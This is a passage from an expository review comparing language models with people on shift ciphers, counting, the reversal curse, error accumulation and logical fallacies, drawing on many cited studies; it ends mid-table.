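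Counting showed a similar pattern, with models often more accurate when the correct count was a multiple of ten. Multiples of ten are more common in text than their neighbours. GPT-4, for example, counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29. The absolute correlation between its accuracy and a number's frequency in text was 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the number's size. Frequency was the better predictor for every model except Llama 3. People also prefer round numbers when estimating how many beans are in a jar, but they have little reason to when counting 29 letters one by one.

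### Common tasks and rare ones

To measure task frequency, McCoy and colleagues searched a large collection of web text for each kind of shift cipher. The most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with these three shifts but less than 3% with any other.

The main comparison is between rot-13 and rot-12. They require the same procedure, but rot-13 is over 100 times as common in internet text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all did significantly better on rot-13, while Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored close to zero on both. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" from rot-12. Given a message with a shift of 10, it incorrectly wrote the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be"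 speech.

The Bayesian account fits these failures well. When a model can hardly read the code, the likelihood is nearly the same for every sentence, so the output depends mostly on the prior, which is high for famous quotations. Producing an unrelated quotation looks much less human than writing "changed" for "chanted". A person who couldn't decode a message would probably leave gaps or give up rather than write a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with it.

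One possible objection to comparing rot-13 with rot-12 is that a shift of 13 is exactly half the alphabet, so a model that moves letters in the wrong direction still decodes rot-13 correctly but gets rot-12 wrong. Two findings count against this objection. Models also scored highly on shifts of 1 and 3, which don't have this symmetry. And in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) accepted answers shifted in either direction, and the accuracy of the models they tested did not change.

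The other pairs of tasks mostly gave the same result. Models were better at forming acronyms from first letters than from second letters. All five were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 calculated (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, much more reliably than (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. Models also did better on Pig Latin than on "Boar Etruscan", a version McCoy and colleagues invented that uses the ending "-uv" instead of "-ay". For decoding, this difference was significant only for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

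Some of these pairs may not be equally hard for people either. Children learn the alphabet forwards, so most adults are probably slower at sorting a list in reverse alphabetical order. The two formulas make a fairer comparison, since a person working on paper would need the same steps for both. But someone who converts temperatures every day might remember some answers.

### When rare inputs matter

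Input probability had little effect on most tasks, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. GPT-4 encoded likely sentences into rot-13 more accurately than unlikely ones, but GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The exception was the birthday task, in which all five models did much better on likely names. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so it must have learned the birthday in training.

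Later evidence supports this. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested whether models assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, using common, rare and very rare words. As the words became rarer, the models assigned the sentences steadily lower probabilities. But between the common and the very rare words, the accuracy of seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on sentences that required knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can be used in the passive. When a visible word ending showed which sentence was grammatical, as with singular and plural agreement, accuracy held steady or improved.

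Rare input can even improve performance. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models, mostly from 2024, counted the items in short lists. All seven scored 7 to 24 percentage points higher with random strings of letters and digits than with common English words. This may be because random strings are easier to tell apart.

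### Writing out the steps

Most of the experiments so far required an immediate answer, whereas a person would normally decode a cipher letter by letter. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B a worked example and instructed them to decode one letter at a time. GPT-4's accuracy on seven-letter words, which had been zero for most shifts, rose to an average of 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the kind of reasoning required, but did so unreliably with letters.

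Writing out the steps did not remove the effect of output probability. GPT-4's accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70%, depending on how likely the hidden word was. Likely words included "mariner", and the least likely were nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

The distance each letter had to move also mattered. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then recovered between 20 and 25. The best explanation is that the models took the shorter way round the alphabet, since moving a letter back 25 places gives the same result as moving it forward one. For a shift of k, the shorter way takes min(k, 26 − k) steps. If each step goes wrong with probability p, the formula for independent errors in a long sum applies here too, and the chance of decoding a seven-letter word is

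(1 − p)^(7 × min(k, 26 − k))

With an invented error rate of 1% per step, this gives an accuracy of 81% for a shift of 3, 43% for a shift of 12 and 93% for a shift of 25. Prabhakar and colleagues call this pattern noisy reasoning, meaning a real procedure with some chance of a slip at each step. A person counting along the alphabet would probably show the same pattern.

Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which doesn't fit the formula because that shift requires the most steps. The jump presumably occurred because the models had seen so much rot-13. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combined memory, a preference for likely words and a noisy version of real reasoning, rather than relying on reasoning or memory alone.

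### A model trained to reason

In October 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of their study on the preview version of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). If the embers come from next-word prediction, o1's additional training in reasoning might weaken them.

Training for reasoning weakened the effects of probability but didn't remove them. OpenAI's o1 was often more accurate than earlier models, especially at swapping articles, but it did better on likely answers in all four tasks that tested output probability. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

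Task frequency mattered much less for o1 than for earlier models. o1 formed 100% of first-letter acronyms correctly and 99.9% of second-letter ones. Scores this high can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting it alphabetically than in reverse alphabetical order. It was also better at rot-13 than at rot-12 when the hidden message was unlikely.

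The length of o1's reasoning provided a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI concealed the reasoning but reported how many tokens it took. In all four tasks, o1 used more tokens when the right answer was unlikely. It also used many more for rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than for the common versions, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. In the other three pairs of tasks, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens.

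McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Writing out a chain of steps is itself text generation, so it may favour likely text. Or the model may evaluate several lines of reasoning and select the one whose answer looks most plausible.

Musawi and Lu observed something like the second cause in reasoning models whose written steps are visible. They gave QwQ-32B nonsense words to decode. Its steps frequently included doubts about its answers because they weren't English, and it often reached its length limit before giving a final one. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1's steps included the same doubt about one such message, though its final answer was right. The doubt is reasonable, since people rarely encode nonsense and the prompt gave no warning of it. A person might well have rechecked the answer too.

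### Repeats on newer models

Musawi and Lu also tested GPT-4o, in December 2024. With a shift of 3, it decoded all 25 texts made of real words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the real-word texts and 32% of the nonsense ones. The common shift of 3 therefore helped only with real words. This suggests, as Musawi and Lu argue, that GPT-4o had partly memorised how familiar words look in Caesar's cipher. With 25 texts in each group, however, the small differences between shifts may be due to chance.

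Reasoning models seem to depend less on how familiar a cipher is. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini with GPT-4o on several ciphers, including Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Atbash is about as simple as a shift cipher but less common in training text. On Atbash, o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o but worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no comparable reasoning training.

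Better instructions can also narrow the gap. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), automatically written prompts improved the cipher decoding of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, with larger gains on the less common shifts. The prompts may have helped by spelling out what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. GPT-4o still had trouble with a shift of 10, where it often mixed up the positions of "s" and "t".

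A more direct way to study a model's prior is to remove the evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and measured the probability each model assigned to each possible shift. A random string is no evidence for any particular shift, but every model clearly favored some shifts over others. The favored shifts also differed between models, so how often each shift appears on the internet can't fully explain the results.

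Programming can be used to test how task frequency affects stronger models. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems to solve in different languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, the highest score was 11.2%, even when models could run their programs and correct them up to five times.

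These languages have between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python, but their inventors also designed them to be awkward. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which all work on a tape of memory cells. The scores don't simply follow rarity, since Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Brainfuck (86 against 2,028) but a higher best score (11.2% against 6.2%). Rot-12 and rot-13 differ far less in difficulty than Python and these languages do, so they remain the better test of the effect of frequency.

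Models do much better on these problems when they can use tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models edit files and run code without limit. On four of the five languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. For Brainfuck, the models often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29 problems out of 80, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. The models had largely succeeded by turning a rare task, writing Brainfuck, into a common one, writing Python. McCoy and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could run code. They expected this, because a program decodes every message equally well.

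### Counting in 2026

Counting without tools is still hard for current models. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical symbols and asked how many there were. Each model was nearly always right up to some length and nearly always wrong beyond it. The median limit was 50 symbols and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 was reliable up to 317. Turning reasoning on made no difference to the median limit across 77 pairs of otherwise identical models, possibly because a model's notes can't refer to a particular symbol when all the symbols are the same.

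Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, as the earlier study would predict. Others were wrong by exactly 100, and Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a number 100 too low. Dai and Fan suspected that the model was making a mistake in writing the number down, so they asked for the answer in words or with spaces between the digits, but the error was still common. A person counting a long row might also lose track of which hundred they had reached, so this error looks more human than a preference for round numbers. However, Dai and Fan tested no people, and the model may have made the error in a different way.

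Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same lists of 3 to 15 items, and the models tended to give different wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 32B tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. In one comparison, it counted every list of ten correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always guessed too low. If wrong answers depended only on how common each number is in text, models trained on similar text should make similar errors.

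When a model gave a wrong count, the researchers could still recover the right one from its internal state 85% to 96% of the time, using a simple statistical readout. This resembles the distinction between competence and performance that Millière and Rathkopf draw, since the model had the information but didn't produce the right answer. The result doesn't prove that the model could have used the information, because a readout can find patterns that don't affect the answer.

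### What the results say about people

McCoy and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't show that models and people differ here. They acknowledge that people also often do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one, and read likely sentences more easily than unlikely ones. They suspect that people are less sensitive to probability, because a person can hold a procedure in mind and apply it to any shift. That is plausible for someone with pencil and paper, but less obvious for someone who has to answer at once, which is closer to what most of the models had to do.

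To compare models with people, they recommend first characterising the model through experiments based on what it was trained to do, then asking which of its characteristics people share. Researchers who skip the first step will usually use tests designed for people. An accurate model looks human on such tests because there is often only one right answer. Its mistakes may look human too, because the tests were designed to catch the mistakes people make. A test of whether people can decode rot-13, for example, would not vary how ordinary the hidden sentences are.

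The second step is still missing for the cipher experiments, but it would be easy to carry out. People who know rot-13 could decode the same sentences, some with plenty of time and some in a hurry, and the experimenters could count how often they wrote "changed" for "chanted". The experimenters could also test rot-12. If hurried people wrote "changed" about as often as GPT-4 but decoded both ciphers equally well, models would resemble people in their sensitivity to output probability but not to task frequency.

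The two-step method can make models seem stranger than they are in ordinary use, because experimenters who start from the training objective look for the failures it predicts. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that would produce such failures. Tests made for people have the opposite bias and can make models seem more human.

The results also don't show that next-word prediction causes these errors. McCoy and colleagues say that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a text is, and that any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks. They also set aside the effects of post-training because it is much shorter than the first stage of training. To separate the effects of next-word prediction from these other causes, researchers would need to compare these models with ones not trained left to right.

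## Facts learned in one direction

To find out which mistakes come from left-to-right prediction itself, researchers can compare models trained that way with models trained differently. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named one well-studied mistake that suits this comparison. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer who B is. For example, a model trained on the invented fact "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" may correctly answer who Daphne Barrington is, but fail to answer who directed "A Journey Through Time".

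### The 2023 experiments

Berglund and colleagues made up celebrities so that no model could have read about them. They trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on new questions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
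|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly a matter of scoring, since a name is easier to match exactly than a description.

Training may make an answer more likely without the model producing it, so the researchers also checked the probability GPT-3 gave to the right name, given the description. It was no higher than for a random name. Larger models had the same problem, and so did models that also trained on other facts stated in both orders. Yet models could easily get from "A is B" to "B is A" when the fact was in the prompt, but not when they had learned it in training.

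The second experiment used facts about real people. GPT-4 named a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time. When asked about the parents it had named, it identified their famous child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but didn't name him when asked who her son is. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Post-training might also have taught GPT-4 to withhold information about private people, although Llama base models, which had no post-training, showed a similar gap.

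### Why the sentence teaches only one direction

When a left-to-right model trains on "A is B", it has to predict B after seeing A, but never A after seeing B.

A very small model makes the consequence clear. Suppose it stores a weight w(A→B) for how strongly A suggests B, and a separate weight w(B→A) for the other direction. The probability of B after A is

p(B | A) = exp(w(A→B)) / ∑ exp(w(A→C))

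where the sum runs over every token C in the vocabulary. Training on the two-token text "A B" raises w(A→B) and lowers A's other weights. The weight w(B→A) doesn't appear in the formula, so training leaves it alone. If all weights start at zero and the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, both probabilities start at 0.001. The probability of B after A then climbs towards 1, while the probability of A after B stays at 0.001 however long training lasts. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove this for a transformer with one layer, adapting an earlier result.

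Larger models don't use such a simple table, and learning something about A could in principle change how they represent B. Berglund and colleagues suspect the reason this doesn't happen is that each training step improves only the current prediction, regardless of what the model may be asked later.

Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that reversing every training text would give the model an equivalent learning problem, so a model that read from right to left would presumably have the opposite blind spot.

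Training on more text only partly helps. Popular facts appear online in both orders, which hides the problem, but most facts are rare. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) expected the problem to persist even in a model trained on the entire internet. They instead trained on every text twice, the second time with the word order reversed but chosen parts, such as names, left intact. This greatly improved answers to reversed questions.

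### Models that fill in blanks

Some language models, called masked diffusion models, start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, as Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diffusion Language Models*. In training, they learn to restore randomly hidden tokens using the words on both sides, so they sometimes have to predict A from B.

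An early sign that this matters came from GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama got nothing right. In a broader comparison, Jeon and colleagues trained five models further on facts stated in one order, then asked about those facts in both orders. These are their results on T-REx, a set of facts about named things.

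| Model | How it generates text | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Dream began as a left-to-right model and was converted later, which may be why it does worse than LLaDA. Qwen 3.5 is a reasoning model, but that didn't help it here. The comparison counts against the idea that the task itself causes the reversal curse, because a different kind of model learned the same facts and failed much less often.

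Jeon and colleagues found a gap in the usual explanation of why masked models do better on reversed questions. Hiding A in "A is B" gives "___ is B", where the blank comes before B. The reverse question is "B is ___", where the blank comes after B. Learning to fill in the first blank doesn't automatically help a model fill in the second.

Their answer is that the two cases share a stored weight. In a one-layer masked model, B adds this amount to the score of A:

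α × w(B→A)

Here α is the attention from the blank to B, or how much the blank draws on that token. In most current designs, word positions affect α but not w(B→A). Training on "___ is B" raises w(B→A), and "B is ___" can then use the same weight if the attention from the blank to B is still high enough.

The researchers tested this by changing only how a one-layer model encodes position. The model got 43.1% of reversed items right on sequences of ten tokens with a common method called RoPE, whereas a left-to-right model got none. It got 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the tokens themselves, so that the weight is no longer fully shared, and 99.8% with a third method, under which attention carries over better from one order to the other. All three versions learned the trained order almost perfectly. This is good evidence for the theory in small models, though the theory doesn't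 cover how a model learns that "child" is the reverse of "parent".

Masked models still have trouble with reversal. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on sentences of the form "A's parent is B" and then asked four questions:

| Question | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | As trained | 92.00% |
| Whose child is A? | As trained | 24.45% |
| Who is B's child? | Reversed | 46.73% |
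| Whose parent is B? | Reversed | 24.92% |

The second question goes in the trained direction, from A to B, yet LLaDA did worse on it than on one of the reversed questions, so much of the trouble came from the wording. He and colleagues also attribute about 27% of errors to names the model pieced together wrongly. Training LLaDA to predict whole names, along with some reversed examples, raised its score on "Who is B's child?" only to 49.83%.

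### One fact or two?

A model that answers correctly in both directions might store the fact once and read it either way, or it might store two separate associations. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little evidence of a single stored fact.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, which writes from left to right, with a copy of each training sentence placed before the original, sometimes with A blanked out. In "___ is B. A is B.", the model has already seen B when it has to predict A. On invented celebrities, this raised its accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45.0%. BERT, an older masked model, reached 86.4%. When the researchers never hid A, both models scored 0%, as the explanation from training predicts.

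They then compared each model's internal state when answering a question with its state when answering the reverse, and found that the two were far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The classifier could detect only simple links, so a more complicated one could still exist.

This is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' account. In their small model, w(A→B) and w(B→A) are separate numbers, and masked training happens to train both. A model can therefore give the right answer in both directions without representing the two answers as one fact.

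### Curing a left-to-right model

Changing the training data can also help a model that never sees the reversed fact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, worked with a small Llama model and 100 invented married couples. If Alice is married to Bob, the model trained on three questions:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
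- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The last two add no information about who is married to whom, but the model then answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly about half the time, compared with almost never after training only on the forward fact. It learned best when the first question appeared six times as often as the others.

The fix is fragile, and a simpler version with "The name of Alice is? Alice" in place of the second question didn't work at all. The full version's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when each name was a single token to 10% when names were three tokens long. The model also tended to learn a bad shortcut and answer that the wife of Bob is Bob.

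Name length also matters in Wang and Sun's *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025). They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts in which a single symbol stood for each person or thing. The models saw many facts in both directions and some in only one. They learned to reverse the one-direction facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. They began to have trouble when the symbols were replaced by names made of several tokens.

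Wang and Sun suspect that a model represents someone it reads about differently from someone it is about to name, and fails to connect the two representations. They believe people make such connections easily. For example, a reader who learns about the host of the 2024 Olympics and the centre of the French Revolution at different times will connect both with Paris.

Left-to-right prediction isn't enough to cause the reversal curse. It doesn't train the reverse association, but the model may still form it, depending on the rest of its training and how it represents names.

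### The gap in larger models

By 2026 the gap was much smaller in the best models, at least for facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they first gave it the original passage up to the missing name. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. For the facts it had stored, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original order and 74% in reverse. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Changes in wording had no significant effect, unlike in LLaDA's results.

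In multiple-choice format, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models know the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model could also answer correctly using only the direction it learned. If it is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and sees Oasis among the options, it can start from Oasis and recall the club, without any stored link from the club to the band. Reasoning might help in a similar way, if the model thinks of likely bands and checks each one.

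### Forward and backward recall in people

People do something like this with the alphabet. When asked which letter comes before Q, a person may start at L or M and recite forwards until they reach Q. Most people are slow at reciting the alphabet or a poem backwards. Berglund and colleagues cite five studies in which people found backward recall harder than forward recall.

Several of those studies use short lists, such as digits, that people repeat soon after hearing them. Recalling a fact is closer to recalling one half of a learned pair. With pairs of unrelated words, people can usually recall either word from the other about equally well, a result psychologists call associative symmetry. Language learners are one exception. An English speaker learning French may understand "parapluie" on a page but fail to recall it when asked for the French for "umbrella".

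Calderon and colleagues compare the models' failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person is sure they know the word and can often find it by thinking about related things. They also point out that people can recognise answers they can't recall. They call these parallels suggestive but don't claim that the processes are the same.

The parallel fits GPT-5 better than the GPT-3 models of 2023. People with a word on the tip of their tongue often know its first letter, so they have partial access to it. GPT-3 assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one, which suggests that it had nothing to retrieve. Berglund and colleagues knew of no human ordering effect as stark as this.

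The difference may arise because a person reading "A is B" has both halves in mind at once and can think about the fact in either direction before storing it. Language models can do this too when the sentence is in their prompt, but ordinary training doesn't require it. People and models share some difficulty with backward recall, but a complete inability to reverse a simple fact seems unique to models.

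### The argument from accumulating error

Critics also blame left-to-right generation for a second kind of failure, in which errors build up as a text gets longer. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that this dooms autoregressive models. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a text of n tokens contains no error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the formula (1 − e)ⁿ gives a 100-token answer a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being right. For 1,000 tokens the chance is about 0.004%, so a long answer would almost never be right. The same formula described borderline carries in long sums, where the assumption of independent errors was fairly accurate.

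It works less well for ordinary text. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point out that models write several coherent pages at a time, which the formula makes all but impossible at such an error rate. They argue that only some tokens matter much, such as a name or the word "not". One study they cite found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If k tokens are of this important kind, the chance of a correct text becomes roughly

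(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate for important tokens and e_non the much lower rate for all others.

Dividing tokens into important and unimportant ones doesn't by itself make a correct text more likely. Suppose all the errors in a 100-token text fall on nine important tokens, with the average error rate still at 1%. Each important token then has an 11.1% chance of error, and the chance of a correct text is 0.889⁹, or about 35%, slightly lower than if the errors were spread evenly. The chance improves only if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a 1,000-token text still had nine important tokens, its chance of being correct would stay at 35% instead of falling to 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues think something like this happens, but they haven't measured all the quantities together on one test.

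Dependence between errors makes a larger difference, because clustered errors leave more answers error-free and make the bad ones worse. Suppose each answer is 100 tokens long, and one answer in ten contains ten bad tokens. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of answers contain no error. Language models plausibly follow this pattern, because after a wrong name the following sentences tend to be about the wrong person.

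The formula also leaves no room for correction. A model can't delete a token, but it can write "wait, that's wrong" and try again, as reasoning models often do. Suppose a text on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and a text that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of recovering at each token. (The second number is invented.) In the long run, the chance of being on the right track settles at

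0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

and stays there no matter how long the text gets. Without recovery, it would fall to zero.

Another remedy is to have a model answer several times and take the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The method helps when a model makes different mistakes on different attempts, but not when it lacks a fact, because then it tends to be wrong in the same way every time.

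### Sticking to an early mistake

These replies refute the claim that long answers must fail, but errors can still accumulate. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this effect in generated text and found that it occurs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that in long tasks, a model's earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes. Making the model larger doesn't fix this, but letting it reason before answering reduces it.

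The same paper shows why small improvements in accuracy matter so much in long tasks. If errors are independent, a model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, while a model with a 0.1% error rate has an even chance of completing about 693.

A model that has given a wrong answer may also go on to repeat or support it. Arbuzov and colleagues describe how a wrong choice at an important token leads to fluent text that fits the mistake. In the Python session that faul_sname posted, for example, the model kept predicting 1.0 for the same division after getting it wrong once. Next-token training would encourage this, because human writers more often follow a claim with support than with a retraction.

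People do this too. Someone who blurts out a wrong answer may look for reasons to stand by it, and psychologists have long studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But the causes may be quite different. A person may want to avoid embarrassment, while a model may be continuing the text in the most likely way. An experiment could test this by giving people and models a wrong first answer and varying whether it is presented as their own. If people defended only their own answers but models defended any answer in the text, the resemblance would be superficial.

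## Fallacies in logic and trick questions

People also favour what they already believe when they judge whether an argument is valid. Here is a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

- All flowers need water.
- Some things that need water are red.
- Therefore, some flowers are red.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the red things that need water might all be tomatoes. The flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form with an obviously false conclusion: all flowers need water, some things that need water are elephants, so some flowers are elephants.

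Psychologists call it belief bias when people accept the first argument and reject the second. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1983 experiment in which people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. Belief bias is one kind of content effect, a change in accuracy caused by what a problem is about while its logical form stays the same.

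The Wason selection task shows another error. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check it, you have to turn over the D and the 7, because only a D paired with some other number would break the rule, and the 7 might have a D behind it. The 3 doesn't matter, since the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people choose the D, but they pick the 3 much more often than the 7. Even academic mathematicians get this kind of problem right less than half the time.

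A familiar rule makes the task much easier. If the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

### People and models on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues gave people and models the same problems, newly written so that they couldn't have been in the models' training data. The first version of the study, from 2022, tested only models, and the version PNAS Nexus published in 2024 includes the human results. In the first round, 625 people in the UK each answered one question from each of three tasks. They did so badly on the Wason task that the researchers recruited another 360 people and offered them 50 pence for a correct answer, but the payment made no significant difference.

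The models were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, so the models could not write out any reasoning.

The easiest task was completing a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models both did well, and whether the logical answer was true in the real world made no significant difference. On syllogisms, both were only moderately accurate, and both did better when logic and belief agreed.

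In the Wason task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Overall, people did no better than chance, although the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did when the rule was realistic. The models were generally more accurate than people. They too did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

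Among syllogisms of the same type, the ones that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models. On the two easier tasks, the models' confidence was lower on problems that took people longer to answer.

The match between models and people is weaker when it comes to giving the same wrong answer. In the Wason task, people tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, such as D and 3. The models made this mistake less often than people did, but more often chose an irrelevant card, such as F. This difference depends partly on how the researchers scored the models, since a simpler scoring method made some models' errors look more like people's.

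Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the content effects. Models may have copied bad inferences from human text. Or people and models may both rely on how believable the content is because this usually helps, since most of what people reason about is familiar and most of the text that models predict is believable.

Bayes' rule, which accounted for "changed" in place of "chanted" in the cipher experiments, makes the second idea more precise. As an invented example, suppose a solver's reasoning favours "invalid" by two to one, but a believable conclusion makes "valid" four times as likely as "invalid" before any reasoning. The odds are then 4 to 2 for "valid", and a solver that samples its answer will be wrong 67% of the time. If it understands the logic better and its reasoning favours "invalid" by fifty to one, it will be wrong about 7% of the time. Content should therefore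 matter most on hard problems, which fits the lack of a significant effect on the easiest task. Since any uncertain solver with sensible beliefs would behave this way, the task explanation may be enough here.

### A theory that predicts the wrong answer

Belief bias doesn't explain mistakes about arbitrary facts, such as which cards are in a hand. The erotetic theory of reasoning, developed largely by the philosopher Philipp Koralus, does make predictions about these. "Erotetic" means "to do with questions". Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, illustrate the theory with a problem like this one:

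- A hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack.
- It contains an ace.
- What, if anything, follows?

Most people conclude that there is a queen. This is a fallacy, because the hand could consist of an ace, a king and a jack. According to the theory, people reach the wrong answer in three steps:

1. They treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers, {ace, queen} and {king, jack}.
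2. They treat the second premise as settling that question, and check how much each possibility has in common with it. The first shares one fact with it, the ace, and the second shares none.
3. They keep the better match and discard the other. The possibility they have kept includes a queen.

A more careful reasoner would first ask whether there might be an ace in either case. This splits the second possibility into {king, jack, ace} and {king, jack, no ace}. Two possibilities now contain an ace, so the reasoner keeps both, and one of them has no queen.

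The order of the premises matters too. Someone who learns about the ace first has only one possibility in mind and nothing to discard. The other premise then divides it into {ace, queen} and {ace, king, jack}, and both remain. People do make the mistake less often in this order.

The same three steps give the right answer to many ordinary problems. If a hand with an ace must also have a king, and the hand has an ace, the steps lead to the correct conclusion that it has a king. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica conclude that a model could learn to commit fallacies from text that mostly contains correct reasoning. This is a common-process explanation that describes the process unusually precisely, and it doesn't require the model to have copied any mistakes. Researchers could test this explanation by training a small model only on valid arguments and then giving it the card problem.

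In March 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave three OpenAI models 61 problems. They asked each model what followed from the premises and, separately, whether the predicted conclusion followed.

| Result | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |
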